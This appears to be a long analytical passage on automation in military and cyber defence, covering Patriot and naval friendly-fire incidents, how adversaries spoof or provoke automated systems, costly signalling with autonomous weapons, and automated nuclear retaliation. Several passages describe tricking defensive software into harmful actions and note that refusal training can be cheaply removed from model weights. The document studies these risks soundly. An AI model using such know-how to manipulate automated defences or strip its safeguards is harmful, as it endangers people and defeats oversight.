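Enemies can cause mistakes without deceiving anyone. On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, eleven days before a different battery accidentally killed the American F/A-18 pilot. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry.

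The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. Their equipment sent a query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The target was an aircraft, and both men in it died.

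The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, not only those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to fit a jet descending to land. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery could have used a second identification signal, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and a poor picture of the aircraft around them. The inquiry board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that the computer fired by itself.

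If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Technology Review* reported that the Defense Science Board also criticised the Patriot's largely automatic operating protocol and the crews' training. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of four military cases including the Patriot losses, points to earlier flaws in how the armed forces buy systems and develop software.

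A human in the loop didn't save the Tornado because the Patriot crew got nearly all their information from the computer they were supposed to check. Hawley writes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. The Patriot crew also hurried because they thought an Iraqi missile might be coming, though none was.

People make similar mistakes with less automation. The *Gettysburg* was defending an aircraft carrier against drones and missiles from the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, when its crew mistook the returning fighter for an enemy missile. They also fired at a second fighter and narrowly missed. The sailors on watch didn't know the identification system wasn't working. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also attributes the error to too little joint training and poor cohesion across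 the group.

In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es during Iranian attacks, as CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced. Press reports summarised in The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) attribute the losses to a Kuwaiti fighter, and so to a human pilot. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports that three Iranian airmen later claimed on state television that their raid had caused the confusion. Iran has an obvious motive for saying so, but the claim is plausible. An enemy can exploit frightened people as well as simple software, so a machine should be compared with a tired crew under attack, not with a careful person who has time to think.

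### Twenty missiles in a minute

Tests usually make an automated weapon look more reliable than it will be in war, because an enemy will seek out the situations in which it fails. Suppose a system misidentifies aircraft in 2 out of 100 kinds of situation, and testers try each kind equally often. Its measured error rate is 2 percent, but an enemy who discovers the two bad kinds can try to create them every time. The Pentagon's directive requires tests against adaptive adversaries, but testers can only imitate tricks they have thought of. According to Hawley, operational tests of new Patriot software were still producing errors like those of 2003, particularly in unexpected situations.

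In an illustrative example with invented numbers, twenty missiles approach a base over 60 seconds, and the defenders have an interceptor for each. A person needs 10 seconds to clear a shot, and each shot succeeds 90 percent of the time. If a person must clear every shot, the defenders fire six times and stop an average of 5.4 missiles. In automatic mode, they fire at all twenty and stop an average of 18.

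Five friendly aircraft are also in view. In tests, automatic mode had a 2 percent chance of hitting each friendly aircraft, so the expected loss is 0.1 aircraft. If the enemy is spoofing the identification signals, the chance rises to 20 percent and the expected loss rises to one aircraft. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the person never clears a shot at a friendly aircraft, though the Tornado case suggests this is generous to the person.

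Automatic fire stops 12.6 more missiles. Based on the tests, the defenders would lose one aircraft for every 126 extra missiles stopped, but under spoofing they would lose one for every 12.6. If the missiles are heading for barracks housing hundreds of soldiers, most commanders would accept even the worse rate. If they are heading for an empty runway that engineers can repair in a day, most would probably not. The case for automatic fire is also much weaker if one of the five aircraft is an airliner.

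The benefit of automatic fire also depends on the size of the attack. One person can approve six shots in a minute, so against six missiles automatic fire stops no more than the person would and still endangers the aircraft. Against eight, it stops 1.8 more missiles, but the expected loss under spoofing is one aircraft.

The enemy also decides whether the attack is real. If it can put twenty false missiles on the radar screen, it may scare the defenders into switching to automatic mode and make them lose an aircraft without launching anything. Suppose the commander would accept five missile hits to save one aircraft. Automatic fire is then worthwhile under spoofing only if the attack is at least 40 percent likely to be real.

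Averages also don't show whether the losses would happen separately or together. Under spoofing, the chance of hitting all five aircraft would be about 1 in 3,000 if the system's errors about them were independent, but it is 1 in 5 if a single false signal misleads the system about all of them.

### Automatic defenders of computer networks

Network defenders face the same choice. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and concludes that AI will not uniformly favour either side. Lohn also considers the claim that cyber conflict moves at network speed in individual engagements but more slowly at higher levels. If so, there is a good case for letting software respond immediately while people decide what to do next.

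Security software can block an internet address, lock an account or isolate a laptop from the network without asking anyone. Its owner could also let it take a server offline, cut off an office's internet or stop a factory's machines. An intruder who gets in on a Saturday night can do a lot of damage before staff return on Monday, so the owner may be tempted to grant all of these permissions.

But an attacker doesn't need to break a system if he can trick defensive software into switching it off. Repeated wrong passwords may lock employees out of their accounts. Hostile traffic that appears to come from a major customer may lead the software to block that customer, and false signs of infection on a hospital's patient records server may lead it to isolate the server. The most drastic action the software is allowed to take by itself limits the harm an attacker can provoke this way. If it is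 also allowed to strike back at the apparent source, which could be an innocent company's hacked computer, it might start a chain of automated responses.

A simple calculation, again with invented figures, suggests which actions an AI system should be allowed to take on its own. Suppose a company would lose 1,000 hours of work to an intruder left alone, and one hour by isolating a laptop. Isolating the laptop is worthwhile if more than one alarm in 1,000 is real. Isolating a server that everyone uses might lose the company 500 hours, so it is worthwhile only if more than half the alarms are real. An attacker who can set off false alarms at will reduces the share that are real, which matters far more for the server than for the laptop.

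Such damage can happen without an attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines and hospitals around the world lost systems at the same time because they used the same security software.

### Between approving everything and approving nothing

Hawley's main complaint about the Patriot's automatic mode is that it is almost all or nothing, giving operators few points at which to influence a decision. Designers can provide intermediate levels of autonomy in several ways.

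One option is to limit where and when a system may act alone. In the missile example, suppose half of the missiles but only one of the friendly aircraft are in the northern part of the sky. The defenders could use automatic fire there and have a person approve shots everywhere else. The table gives the expected results.

| Who clears the shots | Missiles stopped | Aircraft lost, going by tests | Aircraft lost under spoofing |
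|---|---|---|---|
| A person, everywhere | 5.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Software in the north, a person elsewhere | 14.4 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Software, everywhere | 18 | 0.1 | 1 |

The mixed arrangement provides most of the extra protection with a fifth of the risk to aircraft. However, an enemy who learns about it will send all the missiles from the south, and the defenders will be back to stopping 5.4. They would have to move the boundary often and keep it secret, while making sure their own pilots knew where it was. The British inquiry found that the planners who wrote the Tornado's return procedures had not considered the positions of the Patriot batteries.

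The Patriot's history shows why the appropriate amount of automation depends on where a system operates. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley considers that degree of automation reasonable for Safeguard, but the Patriot works at lower altitudes, in a crowded sky where misidentification is much more likely.

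Limits on the type of target are weaker, because they depend on the system to identify the target correctly. The batteries involved in the F/A-18 accident were in automatic mode only for ballistic missiles. The false track looked like a ballistic missile, so the limit didn't prevent the launch. According to Hawley, the Patriot missile's seeker then searched for the missing target and found the aircraft instead.

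Another approach is to let software take reversible actions first. Network defense software can isolate a suspicious file before anyone deletes it. A ship's computer can warn an approaching aircraft, track it more closely or turn the ship before anyone fires. A Patriot operator can even abort a missile in flight. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who failed to do so in the F/A-18 case. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and attributed it to hindsight. Aborting helps only if someone can tell within seconds that the shot was a mistake.

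Designers can also make a system less autonomous when its inputs look abnormal, for example when two sensors disagree or the radar shows far more objects than usual. Patriot commanders tried a rough version of this after the Tornado was lost. They left the batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before anything fired. The F/A-18 accident happened under this arrangement, because the order to bring the launchers to "ready" also let the batteries fire automatically. If a safeguard changes what a familiar order does, the change needs to be obvious to everyone who gives that order.

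Owners also need to know when a system is getting worse, and good supervision can hide this. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026), a theoretical paper with simulations, gives the example of a system that gets about 67 percent of its work right. Reviewers catch 70 percent of its errors, so 90 percent of the finished work is right. An owner who sees only the finished work will overrate the system and may remove the reviewers. Azevedo recommends basing autonomy on how often the system is right before reviewers correct its work. For a missile battery, that would mean counting every wrong identification by the computer, including those the crew caught in time.

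An enemy can also trigger a reduction in autonomy on purpose, by making the inputs look strange just before a real attack. How much this matters depends on what the system does when it stops acting alone. An attack drone that can't make sense of its surroundings can abandon the strike, and its owner loses a drone and perhaps a target. A missile-defence battery that falls back to human approval during a salvo of twenty missiles will let most of them through. Reducing autonomy therefore suits weapons that search for targets much better than it suits last-ditch defences, which need a fallback that still fires, such as automatic fire confined to a part of the sky that friendly aircraft have been told to avoid.

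## What do autonomous forces tell a rival about intentions?

A commander who puts a missile battery in automatic mode is thinking about incoming missiles and friendly aircraft, but officers across the border watch the battery for clues about whether its owner means to fight. They can't find out by asking. If a country would give up a disputed island to a state willing to go to war over it, a state unwilling to fight has every reason to make the same threat. The country knows this, so it learns very little from the threat. Promises of peace have the same weakness, because a government preparing an attack would make them too.

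### Paying now or paying later

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon compared two kinds of signal that a bluffer would find harder to copy. One is a sunk cost, which a state pays whatever happens next. Sending ships and troops towards the island is an example. Suppose one government values the island at 20, another values it at 5, and the mobilisation costs 6. The second government wouldn't bluff this way, because it would be paying 6 for something worth 5. The first would still gain 14 if the target gave in. A target that sees the mobilisation can therefore work out that it faces the first kind of government.

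A state that ties its hands suffers for it only if it backs down. A president who vows on television to take the island would look weak if she then dropped the matter, and might lose the next election. Her public vow gives her a new reason to fight.

Some acts signal a country's resolve both by costing it money and by making it harder to back down. During the Cold War, the few thousand American soldiers in West Berlin could not have stopped a Soviet attack. But keeping them there cost money every year, and their deaths would have made it very hard for a president to stay out of the war. Strategists call such a force a tripwire. Drones would make a poor tripwire because nobody would mourn them, so their loss would put less pressure on a president to fight.

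### Cheap wars and believable threats

*Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) examines what happens to these signals when one side can fight with machines and the other can't. It assumes that a state will carry out its threat if its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds its losses from fighting.

A state with a 0.7 chance of winning an island worth 10 can expect to gain 7 by fighting, before subtracting its war losses. If it would lose 8 in the war, it would end up 1 worse off, so its threat to fight is a bluff. If it would lose only 2, it would end up 5 better off, and the threat is genuine. A state can tie its hands by making a public vow that would hurt it to break. If the bluffing state would lose 2 by backing down after such a vow, fighting becomes the smaller loss and the threat becomes real. Some strategists would go further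 and let a machine retaliate automatically, so that no leader could back down.

Now suppose the cost of 8 consists almost entirely of the lives of the state's own soldiers and pilots, and autonomous weapons reduce it to 2. A weak target can see that war is now worthwhile for its opponent, so it takes the threat seriously even though lining up drones at the border cost very little. The target has a 0.3 chance of winning, so if the island is also worth 10 to it, it will resist only if war would cost it less than 3.

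Drones at the border don't make a threat to attack believable if the target can retaliate heavily enough. Suppose its missiles would do 8 worth of damage to the attacker's cities. Autonomous weapons would reduce the attacker's total losses from 16 to 10, but that is still more than the 7 it expects to gain. Between states that can do each other this much damage, Sterbenz and Trager expect older, more painful signals to survive, and they think risking soldiers will become more persuasive as machines make it less necessary. A state that confronts a major power with drones alone may therefore convince it that the state doesn't consider the issue worth a soldier's life.

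Lowering the cost of war also makes a state willing to fight over less valuable things. At a cost of 8, the state will fight for the island only if it is worth more than about 11, but at a cost of 2 that threshold falls to about 3. Sterbenz and Trager suggest that American drone operations in Pakistan, Yemen and elsewhere may partly reflect this.

Private diplomacy is also a weaker signal for a very strong state. A private demand can persuade because making it is risky, since the other side might arm, find allies or strike first. A superpower facing a weak state runs little of this risk, so its private warnings are less informative, a problem political scientists call "Goliath's curse". It can still build a reputation by fighting over one issue so that others will believe its next threat. But the target also wants a reputation for standing firm, which gives both sides an extra reason to fight.

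The argument is deduced from a model, and it depends on the drones being able to win. Aircraft can bomb an island, but someone has to occupy it. If drones alone had only a 0.15 chance of securing it, the expected gain of 1.5 would be less than even a cost of 2, and the threat would be a bluff again. The argument also depends less on autonomy than the paper's title suggests. War costs less in the model mostly because no soldiers are sent to fight, and remotely piloted drones make that possible too. The paper's evidence for low costs is that no pilot died in 568 American drone strikes between 2002 and 2015, but people chose the targets in those strikes.

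### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The presence of a crew was not the only difference between the two incidents, so Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, set up a comparison that better isolated its effect.

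He recruited 28 people with military experience and assigned them at random to seven teams, each playing the planning staff of an American air operations centre. A fictional country, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. Four teams had lost a Predator drone, while the other three had lost a crewed MC-12 and the four people on board. The scenario was otherwise identical, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

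All three teams that had lost a crew recommended a military strike. Two of them also proposed sending troops into Katunia to recover the bodies, although they knew this could make the crisis worse. None of the four drone teams recommended a strike. They preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force.

The discussions suggest why. Players joked about the lost drone, and one team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator". But three of the four drone teams worried that doing nothing would make the United States look weak, and that the next target might have people in it. Teams that had lost a crew talked about the dead and never mentioned the price of the aircraft.

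Seven teams is a very small sample. If three teams were going to choose strikes whatever the type of aircraft, chance would put exactly those three in the crewed group about once in 35 times. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the downing of a drone than to the downing of a crewed aircraft, even if its pilot had been rescued. So the difference doesn't depend entirely on someone having died.

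All the players and officers were American, and none of them had to answer to voters. The Predator was also an ageing aircraft that the players considered disposable. In 2019, however, Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million, and President Trump responded with a cyberattack instead of airstrikes, stressing that nobody had been on board. Lin-Greenberg expects a side to run out of patience if it keeps losing drones, particularly if it has few of them.

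The drawback of this restraint is that rivals will shoot down drones more readily if they face little punishment for it, as Lin-Greenberg found in another war game. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, an article about his later book, describes a similar pattern in Europe. Russia frequently flew drones into NATO territory in 2025, and NATO countries typically tried to shoot them down. But when three Russian fighters entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO forces intercepted them without firing. Leaders also send drones on missions for which they wouldn't risk a pilot, which makes these encounters more frequent. A drone crossing the border is therefore weaker evidence than a crewed aircraft that a government is ready to fight.

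### Whose decision was it?

The Predator in the war games had a pilot on the ground, so nobody doubted that a person was flying it. With a more autonomous aircraft, the other side can't be sure. Suppose an armed drone sinks a patrol boat near the disputed island. The drone's government may have ordered the attack. A commander may have set the drone to attack any armed vessel in the area, leaving the software to pick that boat. A fault may have made the drone mistake the boat for something else, or an outsider may have fed it a false position. The boat's owners would want to respond very differently in each case, but they can't tell from the explosion which one happened.

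Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* points out that people tend to assume an ambiguous act was deliberate. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The Americans said the crew had mistaken it for a fighter. Iran's government insisted that the attack was deliberate, and some historians think it took the attack as a sign that the United States was about to join the war on Iraq's side. About two weeks later Iran accepted a ceasefire. If those historians are right, the mistake affected Iran as a deliberate and credible threat would have.

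People made the decision on the *Vincennes*, and the reaction might have been harsher if software had made it. Just Security cites research suggesting that security experts are less forgiving when an AI-directed system accidentally shoots down an aircraft than when a person does. They may want to punish the rival for letting a machine decide. In related survey experiments that Lin-Greenberg presented at the Cato Institute, American national security practitioners made significantly different choices in a crisis when either side used AI. Removing the crew from an aircraft thus seems to calm the side that loses it, but removing the person who decides may anger the side it attacks.

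A state could exploit doubt about whether a person or the software decided to attack. It could order the attack on the patrol boat, blame a software fault and apologise. If its neighbour accepted the apology, the state would have sunk the boat with few consequences and learned how quickly the neighbour's forces react. An honest state would apologise in the same words, so the neighbour could learn no more from the apology than Moscow might have learned from a denial over the hotline in 1983. After two or three such claims, the neighbour would probably stop believing them, even when the fault was real.

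If an autonomous drone carries out an attack that its government didn't order, the government can make its denial more believable by giving up something that a lying government would want to keep. It might ground every drone of that type, compensate the victims' families and let neutral engineers examine the drone's records. A government that had ordered the attack would lose the use of a weapon it wanted, and the engineers might discover the lie.

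The wrong government can also get the blame. In March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an old Soviet-designed drone flew across Romania and Hungary and crashed near a student dormitory in Zagreb, Croatia. Croatian officials said it had carried a bomb. Russia and Ukraine each denied it was theirs. Nobody was hurt, and Croatia had no reason to rush a response. If the drone had hit the dormitory, the Croatian government would have faced demands to respond before it knew who had sent it.

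CNAS (2024) recommended that the United States and China agree on standard signals for uncrewed craft, including one to indicate that the owner has lost control. Similarly, a ship that can't steer already shows two red lights at night. The signal would help honest navies avoid each other's runaway drones. But an attacker could fake it, and an honest owner might hesitate to announce that its drone is out of control and easy to capture. The signal would be most useful if states had publicly promised never to fake it, because a government caught cheating would then lose the benefit of the doubt the next time.

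### Signals of restraint

A government may also want to convince a rival that it will hold back. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) distinguishes four kinds of cost, including Fearon's two. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied the scheme to AI in its 2023 study *Decoding Intentions*.

| Signal | When the sender pays | What the cost depends on | Example in AI |
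|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Whether it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once | Nothing it does later | Building test facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, perhaps for years | Nothing it does later | Continuing checks on how data centres use AI chips |
| Reducible costs | At once | Its later conduct can recover some of the cost | Investing in AI whose workings people can interpret |

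An action is a useful signal of a state's intentions only if a state with worse intentions would refuse to take it. Several of these examples look weak by that test. An aggressive state would also pay for AI that its engineers can understand and for good test facilities, because it wants weapons that work. Continuing checks on chips are more convincing, since they would hinder a secret programme.

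Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, analyse the harder case of how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not destroy them as independent states if AI gave it overwhelming power. If it can't persuade them, they may attack before it gains that power. Sunk costs would not reassure them. Suppose that avoiding such an attack is worth 10 to either a peaceful or an aggressive state. The aggressive state also hopes to gain perhaps another 50 from later domination, so it would accept any sunk cost that the peaceful state would.

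Tying hands works better in principle, because only a state that breaks its promise is penalized. But the penalty has to be larger than the gain from breaking the promise, which might be enormous. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country benefited, and a state with overwhelming power would hardly need anyone's trust. They therefore see more potential in reducible costs, such as placing valuable assets in escrow and forfeiting them if the state breaks its word. States have little experience with this, and the assets might still be worth less than the gain from cheating.

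Intentions can change as well. A foreign government that had fully believed the Biden administration's policy on military AI would have had to reassess after President Trump's June memorandum. Regular talks help a little because they give each side recent evidence about the other's aims.

### Control that leaves a trace

A promise to keep a person in the loop constrains a government only if someone would notice the government breaking it. Operator approval is optional on a drone like the Altius, so nobody abroad would notice if a government stopped requiring it. AI models raise the same problem. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, but Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cheaply undo such training. A government would have to show that its model refuses those requests, that nobody has since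 altered the model, and that the government has no other model hidden. Whether inspectors could check such claims is a large, separate question.

Staffing is easier to observe. Suppose an air force has 600 attack drones and claims that a person approves every strike. If one operator can supervise three drones at a time, launching them all requires 200 trained operators, along with control stations and radio links. A rival can estimate some of this from budgets, recruitment and satellite photographs. If it finds 20 operators, the claim can't be true in a large attack. If it finds 200, the claim is at least possible, and the air force is paying wages it could save by letting the drones act alone. But the air force could remove the approval step on the first day of a war, so the operators are better evidence of how it operates now than of what it plans to do in a war.

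More openness would help a rival's experts interpret intentions, but it would also help the rival's jamming. An air force that explained exactly how its operators approve strikes would show an enemy which communications links to attack. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* lists this tension between transparency and security among the trade-offs officials must manage, and warns that not all signals are intentional.

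The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic probably sent rivals a few signals about American intentions. Anthropic gave up government business over its refusal to allow fully autonomous weapons, which is good evidence that the refusal was sincere. A Chinese or Russian analyst would presumably have been more interested in the Pentagon, which went to considerable trouble to keep that option open. Foreign observers may not separate the company from the government anyway. Patell and Guest cite a study of Chinese military researchers who treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

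Companies also try to signal restraint to each other. *Decoding Intentions* credits Anthropic with accepting instalment costs when it held back its first Claude model until another company had released something similar. A competitor could see that delay and estimate what it cost. Anthropic's later promise to pause development was supposed to tie its hands, but when it dropped the promise it faced some harsh criticism and no obvious commercial penalty. Other developers now have less reason to rely on such promises, including Anthropic's remaining ones.

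In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, predicts more corner-cutting on safety if nobody finds better ways to show benign intentions, because each side will fear that the other is exploiting its caution. He has both armed forces and companies in mind. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues more hopefully that believable signals can stabilise cooperation that would otherwise be too risky. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two AI firms, restraint can depend on the same kind of trust.

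An imperfect signal can still be useful. Patell and Guest stress that an adversary will usually be unsure whether overwhelming power is possible, whether the Americans will get it, and whether they would abuse it. The adversary may need only enough reassurance to make waiting look better than attacking. Similarly, a destroyer captain who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an unfriendly ship will fire on a computer's judgment might switch her own defences to automatic. If good evidence lowered her estimate to 10 percent, she might leave a sailor in charge.

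## Can handing a decision to a machine make a threat more credible?

A president who vows on television to defend an island will suffer politically if she backs down, but she can still do it. If keeping her word would mean nuclear war, backing down is almost always the better choice, and her opponent knows this. De Gaulle doubted American promises to defend Paris for the same reason. Thomas Schelling spent years studying how a state can gain from threatening to do something that would ruin it too.

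### Schelling's two answers

One way to make a threat credible is to give up the power to back down. In a game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling considered a driver who throws out the steering wheel in full view of the other, who must now swerve or crash. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) lists four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would harm the person making it: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing or being irrational.

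Schelling (1980) set out his other answer, "the threat that leaves something to chance", in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A government does something that might start a war even if nobody wants one, such as sending warships into a crowded strait, rather than threatening to start a war on purpose. Strategists call this brinkmanship. Payne, in *AI Arms and Influence*, recalls Schelling's image of two people roped together on a cliff top. Neither would believe that the other would jump, but either can frighten the other by dancing close to the edge.

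Suppose each of two governments would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, and a disputed island is worth 30 to one and 10 to the other. Nobody would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over the island. But a naval standoff with a 2 percent chance of turning nuclear means an average loss of 20 for each side. The first government can reasonably run that risk and the second can't, so the second should withdraw. Threatening a risk of war favours the government that values the island more, but it works only if the risk is real, and the danger grows if each government thinks it values the island more than the other does.

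*Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) discusses Schelling's most mechanical version of brinkmanship, a "little black box" that might start a war on any given day and keeps running until the other side gives in. A 1 percent chance each day amounts to a 26 percent chance over 30 days. Schelling thought that the more automatic such a device was, the less reason an enemy would have to hold out and test its owner's nerve.

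Payne describes the missing steering wheel, which leaves the rival in no doubt, as the opposite of the cliff edge, which depends on uncertainty. A machine that retaliates on its owner's behalf can threaten a rival in both ways, because it removes the owner's choice after a real attack and might also go off when there hasn't been one.

### What the machine has to achieve

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker gains 10 if its attack goes unpunished and loses 90 if it is punished. It breaks even on average at a 10 percent chance of punishment, so it will attack only if it thinks the chance is lower. If retaliation depends on a leader who would be ordering her own country's ruin, the attacker may put the chance at 5 percent, which makes an attack worth 5 on average. The prospect of ruin won't stop a computer unless its designers program it to take that into account, so the attacker may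 put the chance of automatic retaliation at 60 percent, which makes an attack worth minus 50.

The defender also has to allow for a launch by mistake. Suppose automation cuts the chance of an attack by 35 points, from 40 percent to 5. An attack would do the defender 10 units of harm, and a false launch would do it 100 because the other side would retaliate. Automation then prevents 3.5 units of harm from attacks on average, so delegation is worthwhile only if the chance of a false launch is under 3.5 percent. That limit covers the whole time the machine is on, so over ten years it allows about 0.35 percent a year. For a conventional weapon whose mistaken firing would do 20 units of harm, the limit would be 17.5 percent, which is one reason to judge a ship's automatic gun differently from an automatic nuclear launch.

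Even 3.5 percent is too generous, because it doesn't account for what happens if someone attacks anyway. An attacker may want the prize badly or may doubt that the machine will retaliate. The table assumes that the attacker has judged the chance of retaliation correctly, and that the defender loses a further 100 in the war after retaliation.

| | A person decides | A machine decides |
|---|---|---|
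| Chance of an attack | 40% | 5% |
| Chance of retaliation if attacked | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of an attack that leads to war | 2% | 3% |
| Defender's average loss, before false launches | 6 | 3.5 |

Attacks become much rarer, but war becomes more likely even without counting false launches. The defender now saves only 2.5, so the chance of a false launch has to stay under 2.5 percent.

In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) find a similar trade-off in a model of leaders who make it politically damaging to back down. If the damage would be severe enough, the threat deters well and serves the defender best. But some challengers attack anyway, and the defender then resists when it would otherwise have conceded.

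One proposal is to let a law or an algorithm control a government's signals while people still decide whether to fight. Normally a sunk cost has to be large enough that a bluffer wouldn't pay it. But a government could adopt a rule, before any crisis, that sends one patrol ship to a disputed island only if the government turns out to value the island enough to fight for it. If nobody can override the rule, one ship is enough, because an unwilling government couldn't send it. A government that will probably be willing to fight can save money by reversing the rule, so that the ship goes only if the government turns out to be unwilling. The absence of a ship then signals resolve.

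In the model, such a rule leads to fewer wars and a better outcome for the defender than political penalties that are too small to prevent bluffing. It would be difficult to put into practice because an algorithm would have to measure how much a government values the island, which its ministers may not know themselves. The ministers would also want to override the rule whenever a bluff looked useful. Sawada and colleagues leave for later research the case where a government can partly override the rule.

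### Automated nuclear threats in three surveys

No government is known to have tried nuclear blackmail by giving a computer control of the launch decision, so the direct evidence about how people would react comes from surveys. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports three experiments in Britain. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, led the rewrite of Directive 3000.09.

In Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario, set in 2030, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, AI systems would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. They chose Russia partly because, unlike the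 United States, China, Britain and France, it has made no public commitment to keep people in control of nuclear weapons.

In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one version. Those who read the automated version put the chance that Russia would carry out the threat 12.3 percentage points higher than the others did. About 20 percent of them strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 percent of the others. Between 42 and 47 percent still supported crossing it, so automation was far from decisive.

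In the second experiment, in February 2024, about 1,060 people read a milder text that omitted the statement that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. They still found the automated threat more believable. They were also slightly more willing to back down, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

In the third experiment, in October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) read both versions in random order. They put the chance of a Russian launch at roughly 40 percent in each, so automation did not make the threat more believable to them. Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, a difference of about ten MPs. The average answer moved by less than a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale.

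It seems odd that the MPs would give way to a threat they found no more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz, writing about the results in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain or reason with a computer. The MPs may also have thought they could more easily explain a retreat to voters if they could blame an unprecedented machine.

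Respondents also estimated the chance that Russia would launch by mistake, without NATO having crossed the line. In the first experiment, the public put it about 13 percentage points higher for the automated system. The MPs' estimates did not differ significantly, at 26 to 28 percent for both systems. The public's fear of an accident is useful to a government practising brinkmanship, because a frightened population may press its leaders to give in.

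The experiments are good evidence that automation can make a nuclear threat somewhat more effective once people accept that the machine exists. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest". But every respondent read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on. A real government would have to convince its rival of that, which is probably the hardest part.

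### Perimeter and the alarm of 1983

Perimeter, often called Dead Hand in the West, is the closest anyone is known to have come to building such a machine. The Soviet Union put it into service in the mid-1980s. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how it worked. Once someone had activated it, the system used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the Soviet leadership. If there was none, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

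By that account, Perimeter was semi-automatic, because a person made the last decision. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) instead calls it "automatic and largely irrevocable", citing *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history by the journalist David Hoffman. But Hoffman's book describes duty officers in the bunker and reports that the Soviets considered a fully automatic version and rejected it, so the semi-automatic account is more likely.

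The officer's presence might have made less difference than it seems, because he would have been cut off underground with instruments indicating that Moscow was gone. The Patriot crew who shot down the British Tornado in 2003 were in a similar position. Russia may still operate some form of Perimeter. Johnson mentions media claims that the system now uses AI, but outsiders can't confirm them.

The strongest argument for keeping a person in such a system comes from an incident on 26 September 1983, when Stanislav Petrov judged that a Soviet warning of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Relations with Washington were dreadful, and three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. The satellite warning system was new, and ground radars had not confirmed its report. Petrov later admitted that he had put the odds of a real attack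 at about even. If he had reported the warning as genuine, his superiors might have ordered immediate retaliation.

Petrov doubted the warning mainly because of his idea of how a government would start a nuclear war, which no satellite could measure. A programmer could have written a rule to ignore attacks of five missiles, but only if she had thought of that case beforehand. Such a rule would also have shown the Americans how many missiles they could launch without a response.

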